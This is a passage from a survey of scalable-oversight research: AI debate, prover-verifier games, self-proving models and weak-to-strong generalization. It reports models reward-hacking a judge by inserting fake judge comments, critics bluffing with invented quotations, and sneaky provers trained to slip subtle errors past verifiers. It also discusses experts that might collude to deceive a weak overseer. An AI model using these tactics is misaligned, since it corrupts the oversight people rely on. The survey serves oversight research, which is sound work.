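| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
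| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The gain for the first pair depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better under consultancy, and the gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This matters if a developer uses the verdicts to train a model, because approving a wrong solution rewards the reasoning behind it.

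Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained and failed for the other two. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage was not enough to produce a gain.

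In the pairs that did not gain, the judges' written responses show them relying on the critic instead of checking for themselves. Under consultancy, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. Once a critic took part, that share fell to 31%, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic had said. Its score hardly changed, presumably because the critic was about as accurate as the judge had been. The same habit could lead the judge to wrong verdicts if the critic were dishonest.

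Rebuttals made no measurable difference. For the three pairs that gained, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases, so a single criticism gave the whole benefit in fewer steps. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not produce the same gain.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether each is necessary or whether both come with more capable models. The researchers call the link between the critic's advantage and the gain a hypothesis. They recommend testing for both conditions before relying on debate, and this testing requires some problems with known answers.

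### Human judges and model judges

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each participant chose between two opposite statements, one true and one false, read a debate about them, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one.

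In the main debate experiment, 38 of 92 judges (41.3%) answered correctly before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did afterward. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% (39 of 80). The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started lower, and its final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's. The experiment is stronger evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

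More confident judges were somewhat more likely to be right. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate judges with those who also took part in group discussions, 61.3% were correct after the debate. Among the 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were correct. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports the opposite for debates in which one side deliberately exploited a cognitive bias. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and judges with more experience of debates did no better. Confidence may therefore be least useful as a sign of accuracy when a debater is trying to manipulate the judge.

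Models that judged the same debates had mixed results:

| Model judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Most of these models could already recall most of the facts, so a debate could add little and could still mislead them.

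To make the models more like people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a particular view. Averaged over correct and mistaken views, debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10. But when GPT-5.2 had been told to hold a mistaken view, its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if they heard good enough reasons. A model that kept its assigned view may just have been following the first instruction.

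#### Juries

The experiments also tested the proposal to replace a single judge with a jury. When Carro and colleagues combined the human judges' votes, giving more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other produced no gain beyond what they got from reading it.

Discussion could make juries of identical models worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held a wrong answer. In panels of different models, these figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, so discussion favored the correct answer. Seven-member panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. The models in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so either kind of variety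 could be responsible.

### Letting the experts settle their disagreement

In a debate, neither side may concede. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried removing this restriction. Two strong models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, they proceed as follows:

1. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the particular premise or step on which they differ.
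2. Each reconsiders its answer in light of the crux, and either keeps it or adopts the other's.
3. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.
4. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, most at graduate level, that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The judges averaged 19.6% alone, 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. When the models gave their arguments without responding to each other, the judges scored 57.0%.

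Debate scored the same as a judge would by tossing a coin between the two models' answers. A judge that always followed the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution. The judge would need to know which model is better, but it could learn this from their track record on earlier questions.

The judge has little influence on how disagreements are resolved. The two models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases the researchers checked. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the better argument persuades the other model. If both models settle on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, the judge almost never rejects it.

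This also explains why the method suits weak judges. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower than debate for the two stronger groups. A stronger judge can learn from hearing both sides defended, and loses that chance when the experts present a consensus.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason in good faith. A weak party that accepts whatever two experts agree on has no protection if they share a bias or cooperate to deceive it. Debate gives the experts opposing goals to guard against this.

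### Debate as a training signal

Debate was originally a proposal for training AI systems, but the experiments above used models that had not been trained on the judges' verdicts. Training can make a judge's weaknesses matter much more, because in reinforcement learning a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn a high reward. If the reward comes from a judge that makes mistakes, the model can learn to exploit those mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

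Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that approved the solution. In the debate version, the same model learned to write solutions as Alice and to criticize them as Bob, who received whatever share of the reward Alice did not get. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

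Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the accuracy of her answers eventually fell. She learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, she did this in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, only slightly higher than the 72.6% reached without Bob. Training with the correct answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

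The debate version also trained more slowly. Its learning rate was a quarter as high, and only half of each batch of examples went to training Alice to solve problems. Some of the delay in reward hacking may therefore be due to slower learning rather than Bob's criticism.

#### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. Without a critic, Alice learned to exploit this judge faster. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice rebut him helped further. With both, she was nearly as accurate as with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal had made no difference.

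The transcripts are less reassuring than the scores. Against the weakened judge, Bob often bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accusing her of misreading the problem. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, but Alice also resorted to writing in capital letters and making accusations.

#### What the critic learned

Bob could also exploit the normal judge. In early trials he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words, even though some subtle errors take longer to explain. They expect debate training without such restrictions would usually teach the players to manipulate the judge.

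A separate test shows that a strong model may be able to identify the right answer and still fail to convince a judge of it. When the researchers trained Bob on fixed solutions with correct labels, he learned to classify them accurately. But when his task was to convince the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for Bob to learn what would persuade it.

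In another test, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and she ended up about as accurate as before, both with and without Bob. This is a fairly mild test, as the researchers acknowledge, since an instruction is probably easier to override than a harmful goal a model has learned.

### Why the results differ

The clearest gains came where debaters could supply facts that the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues' model judges started near 50% accuracy because they could not see the story, and verified quotations gave them part of it. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest that people and models differed in their experiments because the models already knew most of the relevant facts and the people did not.

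When the judge can see everything, how much debate helps depends largely on whether the judge can check the arguments. The Gemini judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet debate helped it a great deal. Jiang and colleagues' judges were similarly weak on their questions, and debate left them no more accurate than a coin toss. A judge that could not find the rule behind a grid puzzle can still test a proposed rule on the examples, but it usually has no similar way to check an answer to a graduate-level chemistry question.

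Whether a model is free to agree with the other side probably matters too. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the proposer, so its disagreement was a sign that something was wrong. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, both sides kept defending their first answer, so the judge learned nothing from their disagreement.

The size of the capability gap has no simple effect. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate could help judges that were weaker than the debaters, provided they were not too weak. Carro and colleagues saw a similar pattern among models, with losses both for Claude Sonnet 4, which is fairly close to the debaters in ability, and for much smaller models. But human judges gained, and the gap between them and the debaters was presumably large.

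Comparing how many problems the debater and judge each solve can also mislead about whether debate will help. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the larger Qwen debater outscored its judge by 8.5 percentage points on programming tasks, and the gpt-oss debater outscored its judge by 8.7. Yet debate produced a large gain for the Qwen judge and none for the gpt-oss judge. The important difference was in how well the critic and the judge could recognize a wrong solution.

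The results on rebuttals are compatible. A judge that can check a criticism doesn't need the proposer's reply, but the weakened judge in the training experiment could barely check anything, so it needed Alice to point out when Bob was bluffing.

The experimental results conflict more seriously on whether truth has an advantage in an argument. In Khan and colleagues' debates it did, and the advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which a single model tried to persuade a person. Models did relatively worse at arguing for a falsehood when the person was already confident of the truth, but truth and falsehood were equally persuasive when the person had little confidence. The advantage of truth there apparently came from what the listener already knew, which is of little use to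 a judge that needs help. Khan and colleagues' judges could favor the truth without knowing it beforehand because they had verified quotations and a second debater to expose false claims.

### From known answers to unknown ones

All these experiments needed an answer key, but debate is meant for questions that have none. The measured accuracy applies to those questions only if judges and debaters behave similarly on both kinds. For example, if a judge is right on 180 of 200 test questions, its accuracy on questions from the same source is probably between about 85% and 94%, but the test can't provide a range for questions of a different kind.

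Questions with an answer key probably favor debate more than open questions do. Someone has already found the answer, often with evidence that a debater can cite and others can check. In most of the experiments with assigned positions, one side also had the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that one of their two experts had answered correctly. On an open question, both experts may be wrong, and if they make the same mistake, the judge has no disagreement to examine.

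Training makes this problem worse because it changes how the debaters behave. In the mathematics experiment without a critic, the judge approved more and more of Alice's solutions. This would have looked like steady progress if there had been no answer key to show that she was getting worse.

Developers could mix questions with known answers into the training and check whether accuracy rises with reward. This would catch the kind of reward hacking that appeared in the mathematics experiment, as long as the model behaves the same way on these questions as on the others. A model that could tell them apart might answer the checkable ones honestly and exploit the judge on the rest. The check may also be impossible for questions about values or with no clear right answer, where Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

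## Experiments that train provers and checkers together

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on the verdicts of a fixed judge, which gave the model time to find the judge's weaknesses. Researchers can also train the judge on the arguments that fooled it, along with the correct verdicts. Most of this work uses the terms prover and verifier from interactive proofs, although the verifier is now usually a neural network.

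Mathematicians can prove that the sum-check verifier is sound, meaning that it rarely accepts a false claim, because its rules are short and exact. No one can prove this for a language model, so researchers estimate its soundness by giving it false claims and counting how many it accepts. If it rejects all of 1,000 false claims, its error rate on claims of that kind is probably below 0.3%. But a prover that finds one of the remaining errors can use it every time.

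*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports typical accuracy for language models that check proofs. The model o3 correctly judged 92% of the proofs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 81% of its own. The errors in these proofs were ordinary mistakes, so the figures don't show how well o3 would do against a prover trained to fool it.

### The prover-verifier game

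*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a game between two neural networks. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and is rewarded for being right. The prover first sends it one message about the question, and the prover's reward depends only on the probability the verifier then assigns to "yes". The two rewards therefore agree when the true answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover gains by deceiving the verifier.

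The result of the game depends on which player is modeled as choosing its strategy first. The other player then picks the best reply to that strategy. (The prover still sends its message before the verifier answers.) Anil and colleagues compared the equilibria with the protocols that are both complete and sound:

| Who chooses a strategy first | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? |
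|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | Yes | No |
| Prover | No | No |

If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send useless messages. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If half the true answers are yes and the messages contain no information, the verifier always gives "yes" a probability of 50%, and the penalty is 0.69. If the messages are informative enough for the verifier to give "yes" 90% half the time and 10% the other half, the average penalty rises to 1.20. Anil and colleagues call the outcome with useless messages "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic.

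If the verifier chooses first, it can adopt a rule that accepts only valid evidence. The prover then does best by supplying valid evidence whenever there is any. As in Gilboa and Samet's repeated games, the weak player benefits from committing first and letting the strong player adapt. But the verifier must choose its rule before it sees the question. Otherwise it could pick "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question, and would never learn to check evidence.

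If neither the prover nor the verifier chooses its strategy first, they can get stuck with the verifier ignoring every message and the prover sending noise, because neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

In one experiment, each image was a grid of 100 red and blue squares that contained a plus sign. The verifier had to determine the sign's color but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of a plus of the right color, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no such plus, the prover sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it.

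A verifier can reach high accuracy during training by recognizing some habit of the prover instead of checking its evidence. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and continued to train the prover against it. They also used an optimizer to search for messages that would fool it. The verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims, while another verifier, trained with a prover that always cooperated, rejected none. (The paper's tables label these scores precision, but they make sense only as the share of false claims rejected, which the text also mentions.) Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen verifier might still accept false proofs that are hard to find.

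### Making solutions easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to language models of the GPT-4 family, using grade-school word problems. Both the models and the problems are now far behind the state of the art, so the pattern of results matters more than the scores.

In one experiment, researchers first trained a prover only to get correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

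The researchers then trained the prover together with a much smaller verifier, in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to convince this verifier. In half the cases its instructions tell it to be helpful, and it gets the highest reward for solutions that are correct and convincing. In the other half they tell it to be sneaky, and it gets the highest reward for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.
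3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's examples and start again from the original versions of both models.

The sneaky solutions became more subtle. An early one rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one answered a problem about two people who share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. Its only error was to give 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three.

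The verifiers became harder to fool, including by new sneaky provers that the researchers trained separately. The researchers tried three kinds of attack. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier whose original training used a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the attacks for several more rounds.

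The method worked only for some differences in strength between prover and verifier. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training was unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they can't rule out that their training settings caused the result.

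A verifier can also learn to recognize the sneaky prover's style without learning to spot errors. By the end of the first round, a tiny classifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly. By the last round, the classifier did no better than chance, so the verifier could no longer rely on such clues. A different reward put correctness for the helpful prover, and incorrectness for the sneaky one, ahead of being convincing. With that reward, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifiers did not steadily improve.

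#### What people could check

The researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected about 16,000 judgments. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the models' training went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax and suggest that having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution for the reader might avoid it.

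There is less evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Training against a small model made solutions easier for people to check, even though no person took part in the training, which is encouraging for human oversight. However, the problems were simple and similar to each other, and the researchers needed to know the correct answer to every one.

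### Neural interactive proofs

In Anil and colleagues' game, the prover sends a single message, so the verifier cannot ask questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) also shows that the game's equilibria match valid proofs only under certain restrictions, such as that the prover's messages involve no randomness.

Hammond and Adam-Day propose a protocol called nip, in which the prover and verifier exchange several messages. Its rewards depend on the verifier's worst-case performance instead of its average performance. If one program in 1,000 always fools a verifier, the verifier can be 99.9% accurate on average, but it fails completely in the worst case. They prove that if a problem has a valid interactive proof, the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate equilibria of nip in which the verifier chooses its strategy first.

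They compare nip with these other protocols:

| Protocol | Provers | Rounds | Problems it can settle in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | 2 | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Two, opposed | 2 | MA |
| Debate | Two, opposed | Many | PSPACE |
| nip | One | Many | PSPACE |
| mnip | Two, with the same goal | Many | NEXP |

NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. MA also allows the verifier to toss coins and occasionally make a mistake. NEXP allows proofs of exponential length. The provers in mnip can agree on a story beforehand but can't communicate during questioning, so the verifier can check their answers against each other. This makes mnip the most powerful in theory. The last column describes ideal players, though, and trained networks may fall far short of them.

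#### Comparing graphs

In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes were isomorphic (the same apart from their labels). The researchers limited the verifier's network so that it could not distinguish some of the graphs by itself.

The verifier learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly with nip, but it did not improve with debate, mnip or the original game. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to a simple strategy that suits nip, in which the verifier picks a random dot in one graph and asks the prover for the matching dot in the other. The verifier cannot ask questions in the original game, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers, as in debate and mnip. The task therefore favored nip, so the result doesn't show that nip is better in general.

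The experiments also varied the size of the verifier. A capable prover helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to learn how to question the prover.

#### Checking programs

The second experiment was more realistic. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program matched a description in ordinary English. Each task had a correct program and one with a subtle bug, which typically changed only seven characters.

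The researchers trained both models for eight rounds on conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. Every protocol was somewhat more accurate than a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip gained the most, about 11%. They also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had far fewer of these than the lone verifier, and mnip had the fewest.

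Part of this advantage came from the training method. The lone verifier and the debate verifier started out rejecting too many programs, and training only on conversations with correct verdicts reinforced this tendency. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones, the lone verifier became much more accurate. The average accuracy of the other protocols changed little, so their lead shrank. But the change reduced the number of cases that verifiers always got wrong, especially in debate.

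The theorem about nip concerns worst cases and a verifier that chooses first. The paper describes more advanced training methods for these conditions, but the experiments did not use them. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the current method as a guarantee of safety.

### Models that prove their answers to a fixed program

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train only the prover. The verifier is an ordinary program whose soundness a person has proved. They call a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and then convinces this verifier that it is correct.

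The experiment concerns the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For example, the model might give 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, and send the numbers 1 and −1 as proof.

1. The verifier calculates 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53, which matches the answer.
2. It checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159.
3. It accepts. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides 53, so no common divisor can be larger.

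If the model answered 51, the second check would fail, because 51 does not divide 212. If it answered 1, the first check would fail, because any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, and checking takes less work than finding the greatest common divisor.

#### Two ways to train the prover

In transcript learning, the model imitates records of an honest prover convincing the verifier. This requires an honest prover or some other source of valid proofs. Sometimes it is easier to choose a proof first and then construct a problem that it solves, but a model trained this way may learn patterns specific to how the problems were constructed instead of a general method.

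In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model needs no examples because it writes its own answers and proofs and earns a reward when the verifier accepts them. It learns nothing until some of its proofs are valid, so Amit and colleagues first trained the model with transcript learning.

They trained a very small model, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
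|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None required |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model gave the right answer without a valid proof in more than a third of cases. A user would have to reject those answers, though every answer the user accepted would be right.

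The best method added to the records intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way of finding the greatest common divisor. The model also proved answers that required more steps than the records showed, so it had learned to do more than copy them. The single run with verifier feedback took more than a month, while training with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes.

Amit and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, transcript learning succeeds with a number of examples that grows at most with the square of the proof's length. These conditions don't hold for neural networks in general, but the theorem suggests that shorter proofs are easier to learn.

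#### From proofs to verifiable rewards

Training models on whether a program accepts their output soon became common. Lambert and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in November 2024, and other researchers have since applied it to medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics. Amit and colleagues describe it as a version of their own method.

These applications have mostly kept the training method without the guarantee. In a 2026 lecture, Paradise said that the verifiers "have rarely been provably sound". For example, a verifier that runs ten tests on a program will accept any program that passes them, even one written only to do so. Paradise leaves open whether a verifier that is sound only on average would still be useful or would lead to verifier hacking, in which models learn to exploit its errors.

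Another open question is whether one model can learn to satisfy many verifiers. So far, each new kind of problem requires a separate self-proving model. Paradise is also working with others on Lean-based verifiers and on a multi-prover proof system for AI systems that do science.

### What each kind of verifier protects against

The proof that the divisor program is sound covers every possible prover, so the program would never accept a wrong answer, even if the small model were replaced with one far more capable than any that exists.

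A learned verifier is not guaranteed to reject wrong answers from every prover. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only for provers from the same model family as the helpful one, since the verifier will have to judge those models' answers. Even within that family, they could try only a few attacks. If a developer upgrades the prover, the old tests are weak evidence about the new prover, so the developer has to repeat them and perhaps retrain the verifier.

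Unlike a fixed program, a learned verifier can judge claims for which no one has written exact rules. Hammond and Adam-Day chose descriptions in ordinary English because they assume that translating them into formal specifications is often impractical. Where someone can write exact rules, a fixed program is safer. Otherwise, the practical options are a learned verifier or a person, and both can make mistakes.

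An honest prover also has more reason to rely on a fixed verifier. It can run the verifier on its own proof before submitting it, and completeness guarantees that every true claim has a valid proof. A learned verifier may reject correct work for reasons the prover can't predict, as the lone verifier did with many correct programs.

Training a learned verifier usually requires a prover that gets better at deceiving it. Hammond and Adam-Day warn of a further risk, that such a prover could also learn to manipulate people. Self-proving models avoid this risk if their verifier is sound, because training then never rewards a false claim.

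## Experiments that train a strong model on a weak model's labels

A weak party that trains a strong one may not be able to check each claim before relying on it, as a verifier does. It labels a limited set of examples, for instance as "correct" or "incorrect", and then relies on the trained system to handle examples that no one has labeled. It has to trust that the system learned the task and not the mistakes in the labels. The strong system also has to rely on the weak one, because the labels define its task, but it will do badly if it accepts every label.

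### The design and the measure

In 2023 no one could test how well people supervise models that are generally smarter than they are, because no such models existed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore put a small model in the supervisor's place. They hoped that the supervisor wouldn't have to teach the strong model anything new. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, might already have given it the relevant knowledge, and the labels would only have to show which knowledge the task requires. The experiment has three steps:

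1. Train a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels the other half and makes some mistakes.
2. Train a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This model is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

All three models take a test with known answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's improvement over the supervisor, divided by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches the supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than the supervisor. In this example, a student that scored 58% would have a PGR of −0.1.

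### Results by type of task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. These models are now obsolete, but the differences between tasks are still informative:

| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, including ethics, common sense and sentiment | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence |
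| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training a chain of intermediate models |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers |

In almost every setting, the strong models outperformed the weak models that supervised them. Results were poorest on the preference task, the one closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training from human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models.

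A positive PGR doesn't show that the supervision improved the student. On chess puzzles, some students trained by very weak supervisors outperformed those supervisors but did worse than the same large model with no training on puzzles.

The chain of intermediate models works like the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues studied. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for the next. The chain helped in chess, where large gaps between supervisor and student hurt performance the most. It helped only slightly on the language datasets and not at all on the preference task.

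The confidence method trains the student on a mix of the supervisor's label and the student's own prediction. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, but the student rates it more likely true than false. Ordinary training would move the student's estimate toward 30%. The confidence method instead rounds the student's prediction to 100% and averages it with the supervisor's 30%. If the student's prediction has a weight of 75%, the target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100%, or 82.5%. This weight starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels have some influence before the student's predictions begin to override them.

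With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method slightly worsened results for smaller students and lowered accuracy on some datasets. It can only help if the student's own predictions are accurate enough to justify the extra weight.

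### Why a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a teacher mislabels 30% of examples at random. A student that can't tell 100 similar examples apart does best to give them all the majority label, which is almost certainly correct. It then gets all 100 right, although the teacher got only about 70. The student avoids the teacher's mistakes because it can't predict where they will occur.

Real teachers usually make the same mistake every time they see the same example. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can correct even these mistakes. Their example of a teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and skips all others.

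This rule would label "an incredible waste of money" as positive. But a student with a good grasp of language represents that review much like other complaints, many of which the rule labeled correctly. Learning the wrong label would make the student misclassify some of those complaints, so training favors the right one. The student can also use the resemblance to classify reviews that contain neither word.

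Lang and colleagues' theorem has two main conditions. Examples with a wrong label or no label must have many correctly labeled neighbors, and the student must usually give neighbors the same answer. A student that only counts words can violate the second condition by looking only for "incredible" and "horrible", which reproduces the rule exactly but leaves the student guessing about every other review. A simple classifier that Lang and colleagues trained on a pretrained model's representations of the texts beat the rule on the reviews the rule had labeled and did reasonably well on the rest.

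A student can also learn to recognize features that its teacher cannot. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove this for small image-recognition networks. For example, a teacher might recognize dogs by their faces but be unable to learn what their tails look like. It correctly labels pictures that show both, and if there are enough of these, the student learns from them to recognize tails. The student can then identify a dog from its tail alone, where the teacher can only guess.

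### How the gain relates to disagreement

A student can be more accurate than its teacher only if it sometimes disagrees with the teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that under certain conditions the student's mean squared error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, which they define as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels.

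For example, suppose a teacher estimates house prices and its mistakes have two unrelated parts. One depends on the size of the house and adds 16 to the mean squared error. The other depends on the seller's name and adds 9, for a total of 25. The student can't see names, so its closest fit to the labels reproduces everything except the part that depends on names. Its error is therefore 16, and its misfit is 9, the same amount by which it improves on the teacher.

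The theorem assumes that the student can represent the true answers. If prices also depended on location and the student did not have that information either, it would disagree with the teacher for a second reason, and this disagreement would make the student worse.

The original theorem covers numerical estimates. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification. The basic result assumes that mixing two possible students always gives another possible student, which is usually false for neural networks. Mulgund and Pabbaraju relax this assumption by considering mixtures of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

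Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove the assumption. They prove that the student's expected gain is at least the expected misfit minus a correction. Training involves chance, so the same procedure could have produced many different teachers. The correction disappears if the student's predictions match the average of these possible teachers, since averaging removes mistakes peculiar to one teacher. In one type of regression, they prove that a large enough student comes close to this average.

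### When the student learns the mistakes

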